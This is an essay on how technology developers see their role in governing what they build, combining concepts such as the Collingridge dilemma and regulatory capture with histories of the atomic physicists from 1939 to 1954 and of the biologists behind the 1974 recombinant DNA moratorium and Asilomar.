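# How technology developers see their own role in governing the technologies they build

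## What it means to treat governance as secondary

Technology governance means steering how people make and use a technology. It includes laws, technical standards, companies' internal rules and social norms. Governments do much of this, but developers do some of it too, and they have long disagreed about how much they should do. Physicists argued over the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, biologists over genetic engineering in the 1970s, and the heads of AI companies were still arguing over their products in 2026. Some expected rules to follow after the technical work succeeded, while others wrote rules for themselves or asked governments to restrain them.

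A "developer" here is a founder, technical leader, scientist or engineer who builds a technology, or the organisation such a person runs. Self-governance means the rules that developers set for themselves and enforce, if at all, among themselves. Enforcement is often the weak point. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser compared the early nuclear weapons complex, the biotechnology of the 1970s and the use of forensic science in American courts, and concluded that experts' policing of themselves is never enough to earn public trust. Three cases are too few to prove that it is never enough, but they do show how such schemes fail. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to delay publications on nuclear fission, he depended on his colleagues' goodwill and could not enforce the plan.

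### Three senses of "secondary"

A developer who treats governance as secondary may think that it comes after the technical work, that it matters less, or that it is someone else's job. People conflate these views, but none of them implies another.

Developers can treat governance as secondary by leaving it to others or by putting it off, even if they think it is important. Suppose an engineer runs a small company that makes delivery drones. She believes that rules for flying over towns matter more than anything in her software, because one bad crash could kill someone and would certainly end the business. She wants the rules in force before the first flight, but she thinks the aviation authority should write them and declines to draft any herself. Her co-founder takes the rules just as seriously and thinks the company should write them, but he sees no point in starting until the drones fly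 reliably.

Gabriel (2020) gives one of the clearest statements of the "later" view, though he criticises it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which he wrote while at the AI company DeepMind, discusses the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem of making an AI system follow values, and people can then load in whichever values they like. Gabriel doubts that the two steps can be separated so neatly. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This fits utilitarian ethics, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness, better than a morality of rights, which forbids some acts however large the total benefit. Engineers who choose this method may therefore narrow the choice of values before anyone has discussed them. Having the machine learn values from human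 behaviour does not solve the problem, since someone must still decide whose behaviour to use. Gabriel presents this narrowing as a possibility and keeps the simple thesis as a design goal. A later review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), similarly warns against technical work that crowds out the question of which values to choose. Both works concern the values inside a machine, which is a narrower matter than governance, but the same worry applies to governance, because developers may close off some options before rule-makers act.

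The nearest evidence for the view that governance matters less comes from engineering schools. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed students at four American colleges and asked how important they considered professional and ethical responsibility, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. In an interview with a professional engineers' society, NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), she said the study included more than 300 students and that concern fell on every measure between the first year and the later surveys, the last of which reached working graduates 18 months after they left. She partly blames a belief that engineers can and should keep politics out of technical work, and a habit of ranking technical skill far above social skill. She also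 found that students' commitments tracked what their own programmes emphasised, which points towards the courses as a cause, though the decline alone would not. Cech called the study a starting point, and concern for public welfare is only a rough stand-in for an opinion about regulation.

The "someone else's job" view has more direct support. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always thought someone outside their own team was responsible for dealing with it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, considered bias in the output the responsibility of whichever client deployed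 the service. Widder and Nafus attribute this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that developers don't need to know how each other's parts work inside. They add that the engineers seemed to be stating facts as they saw them rather than making excuses.

Passing responsibility along can leave it with someone who is unable to take it on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers often withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, so the business that finally uses a system must manage risks it doesn't know about. The paper proposes keeping that business primarily responsible but giving each supplier a share of the responsibility according to its knowledge and control.

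### Why put the technical work first?

One argument for technical work is that it can make some governance unnecessary. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" for solving a social problem through engineering instead of by changing behaviour or institutions. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that a social problem exists because many individuals behave badly, so law, education and persuasion have to influence all of them, whereas solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, a safer car protects even people who still drive drunk despite public campaigns. A woman who uses an intra-uterine contraceptive device has to decide only once, rather than every day as with the pill. Weinberg's favourite project was nuclear desalination, which would give dry regions more water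 without requiring anyone to use less.

Weinberg also made most of the standard objections to technological fixes himself. He wrote that they tend to be "incomplete and metastable", and that they replace one social problem with another. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with frightening the great powers into a partial peace. The bomb left a large advantage to whoever struck first, so he proposed civil defence as a second fix to correct the imbalance. He also accepted that people must take some social action to put any fix into effect. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, detects a hint in the essay that engineers might eventually supplant lawmakers as society's problem-solvers. The essay's tone partly supports that reading, but Weinberg concluded that "technology will never replace social engineering" and that it mostly provides more time.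 He had a stake in the argument, since he ended by urging the government to set its laboratories to work on social problems, and he ran one of them. His essay gives developers who want governance to wait less support than the phrase "technological fix" suggests, because the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to develop laws and institutions.

The law-lag claim is that technology changes faster than law, so rules will arrive late or already obsolete, and developers should proceed without waiting for them. The premise has a good deal of truth in it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says that legislatures and courts have regular ways to update the law, but concedes that they often react after the event and so have little effect. AI developers make the same complaint. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes policymaking as "built for a slower world", and the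 company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". But Anthropic also asks for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The slowness of law can therefore be used to argue for setting law aside or for speeding it up, and choosing between them requires a further reason.

The usual answer to the claim that law lags behind technology is that much of the law never needed to catch up, because it never mentioned a particular technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of injury, contract and fraud can deal with AI as it dealt with earlier inventions. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), which is far less friendly to the industry, also holds that existing laws can reach AI products, and cites copyright, under which Anthropic settled a record claim in 2025. Dickinson uses this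 answer to oppose most new statutes, arguing that early rules freeze early designs and protect the firms already in the market. General law is also limited because a negligence claim compensates a victim after an injury, which is little use if the harm is irreversible or if nobody can trace it to a defendant.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that research on making AI systems behave as intended, like law, lags behind what those systems can do. If lagging were a reason to treat law as secondary, it would also be a reason to treat much technical safety work as secondary. The paper recommends pursuing the legal and technical work in parallel.

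Another claim is that only builders understand the risks. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on American television in May 2023, "There’s no way a non-industry person can understand what’s possible." According to Fortune (2023), he preferred an agreement among the leading companies over early government rules, which he expected to be too restrictive.

Developers know things that outsiders do not, and suppliers' secrecy about risks widens the gap. This is a reason to make developers disclose what they know, but not to give special weight to their judgement about what to permit. Their knowledge is also incomplete. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that a supplier may create a risk without noticing, and that some risks arise only when several companies' components interact in use. Experts can be wrong for a long time if nobody can challenge them. Genus and Stirling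 (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, give the example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut make a deeper objection in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology. They write that studies of technical controversies have repeatedly traced public opposition to different ideas about how to live with a technology, not to ignorance of the science. They fault the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 for discussing only hazards that biologists could assess. Knowing what a machine can do does not settle who should bear its risks or whether people want it. Builders also often lack the legal knowledge needed to write a workable rule. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst, reported in The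 Dispatch's *What Tech Bros Really Think About AI* (2024) that in about a dozen conversations with people worried about AI risk, only one knew of the constitutional free-speech objections to regulating AI, and that person had read Rinehart's own article. His evidence is anecdotal, and he was sceptical of the regulation in question.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem for anyone who wants to postpone governance. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. The effects of a new technology show up only after people have built it into products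 and come to rely on those products at scale. That reliance makes the technology hard to alter, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

Forecasts can speed it up. In Collingridge's example, electricity planners assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be on the safe side. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which appears to vindicate the forecast. A smaller or more decentralised system then looks riskier, though the planners have never really tested it.

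Collingridge proposed a way to live with the dilemma, which Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite him tend to neglect. Since nobody can foresee all the harms, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. This favours low fixed costs, short lead times and many small units over a few enormous ones, even at some loss of efficiency. Genus and Stirling criticise him for never explaining how to identify the people whom a technology affects or how to give them real influence. For the developer who says "later", the risk of delay depends on how reversible the product is. The drone company's co-founder might safely wait if he planned to test ten machines over empty fields, but not if he meant to sell ten thousand first.

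### Regulatory threat and regulatory capture

Developers' motives are harder to judge when they face regulatory threat, the expectation that the state will impose rules if they do not act themselves. A company may find its own rules cheaper than those a legislature would write. Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that, for many American biomedical scientists, showing that self-regulation worked was a tactic for avoiding premature legislation. Dickinson cites similar research on social media companies, which removed harmful posts partly to forestall government rules. The resulting safeguards may be good, but an observer cannot infer that the developer would have adopted them without the threat or would keep them after it passed.

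Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the firms being regulated. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Dickinson attributes this to unequal stakes. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few large firms, which will lobby hard for it, while its cost is spread across a public that hardly notices. Regulators who lack technical expertise also turn to the industry for advice, so the belief that only builders understand a technology can itself contribute to capture.

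A company threatened with regulation tries to keep the state out, but one that wants to capture its regulator invites regulation on favourable terms. A developer who asks for regulation might therefore be sincere or self-interested, and quite possibly both, as critics of the AI companies have been quick to say.

### Statements, conduct and organisational design

Motives are hard to read, so developers' statements, their actions and the organisations they set up should be weighed separately as evidence of what they believe. These often conflict, and each is misleading in a different way.

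Statements are the most direct evidence, and the easiest to produce. Developers address them to investors, recruits, legislators and the public, who want to hear different things. In 2023 Schmidt wanted the leading companies to reach an agreement. On another occasion, MIT Sloan reported, he asked how anyone would get chief executives to agree on anything when they are, "independent of what they say, driven by revenue". Still, statements can reveal reasoning that actions would not. The drone engineer and her co-founder might both launch without written rules, she because the authority was slow and he because he thought rules could wait, and only their explanations would show that their reasons differed.

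Conduct is harder to fake than statements because it can require a developer to give something up, such as by delaying a profitable product or supporting a bill that would bind the company. But conduct also reflects pressure from employers, competitors and the law, and inaction under such constraints is poor evidence of indifference. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed could recognise harm once they stepped outside their role as software engineers, but they did little about it at work because the division of labour put it beyond their reach.

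Organisational design means the boards, charters, ethics teams and review committees that developers create. These look like the strongest kind of evidence because they can bind people after the founders' enthusiasm has faded, but developers can also create them to protect themselves from criticism. James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project, set aside money for research on its ethical and social implications, and said that without such a programme, opponents might have portrayed him as a closet eugenicist. The research was real whatever his reasons. Many large technology companies have staff in charge of responsible AI, but Widder and Nafus, citing earlier research, describe those staff as having limited ability to change anything. The existence of an ethics office therefore proves little until one knows whether it can stop a release, who controls its budget, and who can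 dismiss its staff.

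## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1954

Leo Szilard was thinking about how to control nuclear energy before anyone knew how to release it. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist, by then a refugee from the Nazis in England, realised that a chain reaction might be possible, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus, the nucleus releases two more neutrons, and each of those strikes another nucleus. He patented the idea because a patent was his only legal means of restricting its use, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

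In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Leading British physicists thought the reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also found secrecy alien, since even scientists who felt responsible for how their discoveries were used tended to believe that secrecy corrupted research.

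### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In January 1939 Szilard learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. This fission could sustain a chain reaction only if each split released enough new neutrons. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. In his recollections, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard explained that Fermi wanted to play down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

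On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research in Paris, to say that he might later cable a request for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski therefore knew they had a strong competitor and had no sign that he would withhold his results. No cable came for weeks, so they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

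The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, he concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who took some time to decide.

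Szilard's friends used that time to build a coalition. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him on 31 March to propose a scheme that would protect scientists' claims to priority. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the organisers recruited the editor of the Physical Review. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that a bomb was feasible and that the secret could be kept, but he went along with the plan.

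Joliot refused, and Henry Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Joliot complained in his cable that the American press had reported the Carnegie group's work, but Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues hoped to develop nuclear power, thought a bomb unlikely for many years, and feared losing research money if someone else published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more credible, but Joliot's group still did not believe that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet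 hands.

Szilard replied that the Carnegie results concerned a harmless side effect, and asked again. Joliot answered that he would publish. Pegram gave up, and the Columbia papers went to press. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three scientists alerted theirs in two separate letters. Weart judges that the effort to withhold publication came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because the French objections would have applied to any one of the participants. But he shows that the publication Szilard feared helped start official research on both sides of the coming war.

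### Voluntary review in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard, with Albert Einstein's help, had prompted the American government to set up a uranium committee, and he hoped it would deal with secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who held back their papers, since they had reputations to make. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

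Szilard first asked the Physical Review to hold his own paper on the design of a nuclear reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a uranium reactor can run. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress the measurement, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, rejected it, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart says only that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, because much else hampered the German project.

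This case-by-case persuasion soon failed. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed in May to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process but had not noticed its connection to fission.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then found a better way to restrict fission papers. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and had become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him every paper touching on fission. His committee circulated each paper by mail, released the harmless ones and restricted the others to a small number of researchers. Breit promised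 to publish the restricted papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Within weeks the physicists controlled all American publication on fission, with no government participation.

Breit succeeded partly because France was falling as he wrote his letters. He also had an official position, and he needed the agreement of a few editors rather than of every laboratory in four countries. Similar conditions later helped some industries to govern themselves. The scheme inadvertently alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had vanished from the journals, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

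### The bomb's builders divide

By 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed many of these physicists. Germany surrendered that year without having built a bomb. The Secretary of War's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had a Scientific Panel of four: Arthur Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, recounts that Compton wanted wide participation in the decision and briefed the staff of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory on 2 June. A committee under the chemist and physicist James Franck responded nine days later.

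In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not protect itself by secrecy, by a monopoly of uranium or by building more bombs than its rivals. They reasoned that foreign physicists already understood the basic science and that the Soviet Union was too large to lack uranium. A bigger stockpile might also tempt a frightened rival to strike first. They saw scattering the country's industry and city populations as the only alternative to an international agreement, and calculated the area required in square miles to show how drastic this would be.

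The committee advised against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not international control was achievable. If it was, it argued, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that control required. The government should instead demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It might still use the bomb against Japan later, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. If control was not achievable, the committee expected the first explosion to start an arms race, so it advised the government to delay that explosion and use the time to extend its lead.

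The argument is strong because it does not depend on optimism about diplomacy. However, its two halves lead to opposite conclusions about a demonstration, and the second half depends on secrecy that the committee itself expected to last only a few years. The committee's forecast that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start held up well, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

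Franck's committee did not claim authority over national policy. Its members wrote that they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and that this obliged them to speak. On 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) made a similar disclaimer. Oppenheimer, signing for the Scientific Panel, wrote that its members had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. In the preceding paragraph, the panel had said it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

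The panel advised military use because it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Physicists could judge whether a test would work and how it would look, but how the Japanese government would react was a political question. The panel was therefore giving the sort of opinion it said it had no special standing to give. It also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and asking how they might cooperate. According to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, the Interim Committee accepted the advice on military use on 21 June but reduced the diplomatic advice to a suggestion that President Truman mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam conference.

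Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, tried a moral appeal to Truman. His draft petition of 3 July asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. He softened the text to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The Army kept the petition in its own channels, and Truman apparently never saw it. Gene Dannen, who transcribed it from the archives, found lists, compiled later, that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is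 plausible but not certain.

Compton also had the laboratory polled. Daniels (1945) reported the results to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. The 150 ballots came from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections that took part.

| Option in the July 1945 poll | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring Japan's surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
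| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

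Both sides could cite these figures in support. Some 87% chose an option that allowed eventual military use, while 85% rejected immediately using the bomb in the most effective attack. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people. The poll does show that the Scientific Panel's view was a minority one in Chicago. But the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work and had time to talk, and nobody held a comparable vote at Los Alamos, where the staff were still assembling the weapon.

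Eleven days after Hiroshima, the four panel members sent the Secretary of War a *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945). They told him that the nation could not rest its safety on scientific superiority and had to make future wars impossible. They evidently felt free to speak despite their lack of special competence.

### The campaign for civilian control

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian members. According to the American Physical Society, anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison. Truman wanted quick passage. *The Manhattan Project* records that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, while many scientists in Chicago and at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not.

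The opponents went to Washington and argued that civilians should control atomic energy and that strict secrecy would damage research. TIME's *The Guilty Men*, a contemporary report, describes them rushing from their laboratories into politics and says some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. In November they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*.

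The campaign succeeded at least in putting civilians in charge. Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute on 20 December. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, objected that the substitute was weak on security and gave civilians custody of the weapons. Congress passed it anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. President and the Bomb's historical commentary *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* particularly credits the scientists for arguing that the May-Johnson bill left the military with too much power.

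The scientists won much less on secrecy. The Act that Truman signed created a military liaison committee and made nearly all information about producing atomic weapons or fissionable material secret from the moment it was created. The scientists had defended their own working conditions as well as the public interest, and Congress gave them least on their working conditions. The campaign is therefore hard to describe as an early case of regulatory capture, though milder secrecy rules would certainly have suited physicists.

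### A plan designed around the physics

Domestic law could not prevent an arms race. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, who asked for expert help. A board of consultants then wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the board. The other members were three industrial executives and Oppenheimer, who taught his colleagues the physics and supplied many of the central ideas.

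The board started from the fact that peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. A country needs uranium mines, separation plants and reactors for civilian power, and it can also use them to make a bomb. A treaty that banned only bombs would leave governments free to do everything except the last steps, and inspectors would have to guess at their intentions. In its report, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board concluded that inspection alone could not police competition between nations to develop atomic energy.

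It therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and run the large plants, while countries and private firms could do the safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Any national separation plant would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not need to establish its purpose. The authority would also do its own research to attract able scientists and recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

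Denaturing offered less protection than the public first supposed. It involves mixing bomb material with other isotopes (variants of the same element) so that the material will run a power plant but not explode. Franck's committee had already mentioned it, and the consultants hoped it would let nations operate more reactors themselves. After questions in the press, Groves convened leading project scientists. The Department of State published their finding in a release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which said that denaturing could help but could not make the system safe by itself. Later experience with plutonium suggested that even this finding was optimistic.

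Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. He also proposed that the United States give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal could not take effect without Soviet consent.

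Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but they probably did not decide the outcome. The consultants' original plan also let the United States keep its bombs and expertise during a gradual transition, while other countries would have had to open their territory and hand over their uranium. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had found an ingenious way to avoid judging governments' intentions at a uranium mine, but technical knowledge could not settle which government should disarm first.

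### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body the scientists had campaigned for, held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. One charge concerned his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified. He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He did not think anybody had opposed making it. The government published a censored transcript that year, and the full text later appeared in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

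Oppenheimer made the remark while explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, though out of context it sounds like a creed for developers who want governance to come later. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb, then known as the "super". TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he confirmed that he had subscribed to a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", and agreed that this meant opposing the programme itself and not merely a crash effort. He had therefore considered the political and moral question before anyone had a workable design. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. A year later Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that impressed nearly every physicist who saw it, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He told the hearing that if his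 committee had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951, its report would have had a different tone.

Oppenheimer was testifying with his career at stake, and it was in his interest to present his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb as a response to better physics. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance anyway. In a statement that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, the council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who could suffer for unpopular opinions might give politically safe advice rather than technically valid advice.

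The testimony is therefore some evidence that an elegant design can weaken an objection that had nothing to do with elegance, but poor evidence that builders always put technical questions first, or that Oppenheimer thought they should. If the objection is that a weapon should never exist because of what it would do to cities, a more efficient version is no more acceptable. Oppenheimer said elsewhere in the hearing that the 1949 programme had been so tortured technically that people could also argue against wanting the weapon at all. By 1951, he said, the only questions left were the military, political and human ones of what to do with it.

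His description of the atomic bomb was partly accurate. Szilard had raised the political problem years before the first test, and Franck's committee had done so weeks before it, but they argued about publication, use and international control, and neither tried to stop the bomb from being built. They were driven by fear of a German bomb rather than the appeal of the physics. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt, but almost everyone else kept working after that fear ended.

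## Biologists and genetic engineering, from the 1974 moratorium to mirror life

Unlike the bomb's builders, the leading researchers in the new field of recombinant DNA agreed in 1974 to suspend some of their experiments, most of those for only about seven months. Recombinant DNA is a single molecule that combines genetic material from different organisms. To make it, a researcher cuts the pieces with enzymes, splices a foreign gene into a carrier such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), and puts the carrier into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides.

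Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned one of the first such experiments in 1971. He wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's graduate student and telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs these events from archives, tape recordings and interviews. He had a stake in the story because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued the first federal rules.

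Fredrickson also describes an early attempt at self-governance that worked badly. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted, and he was reluctant to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. James Watson, who had recently become director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were several ways to force him to hand them over. NIH later accepted Lewis's idea and asked recipients to sign a memorandum, but a number of those who signed did not keep to it.

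### The Berg letter

By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two researchers in California, had joined plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the technique that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Two of his listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish their request, which appeared in the journal *Science* in September.

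Singer suggested Berg as the committee's head, and he met six colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, did so in July, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of work:

- **Type 1** was the construction of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations already existed in nature.
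- **Type 2** was the linking of DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viral DNA that can copy itself.

Researchers could continue other recombinant experiments, but in their letter Berg and his co-signatories asked them to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that the pause would delay or perhaps end some worthwhile research.

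The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a safer claim is that no breach came to light. TIME's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' attempt to stop publication in 1939. The physicists had gone on experimenting, so the biologists were asking for more, yet they won agreement more easily. Joliot had heard from two refugees on the edge of a rival group, whereas Boyer and Cohen, who had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone, signed the Berg letter themselves. Other laboratories were also asking the pioneers for plasmids, some of them to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. And the letter promised a meeting within months at which the pause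 might end, which surely made it easier to accept.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

Berg chose the guests for that meeting, which opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virus researcher and one of the organisers, told the audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

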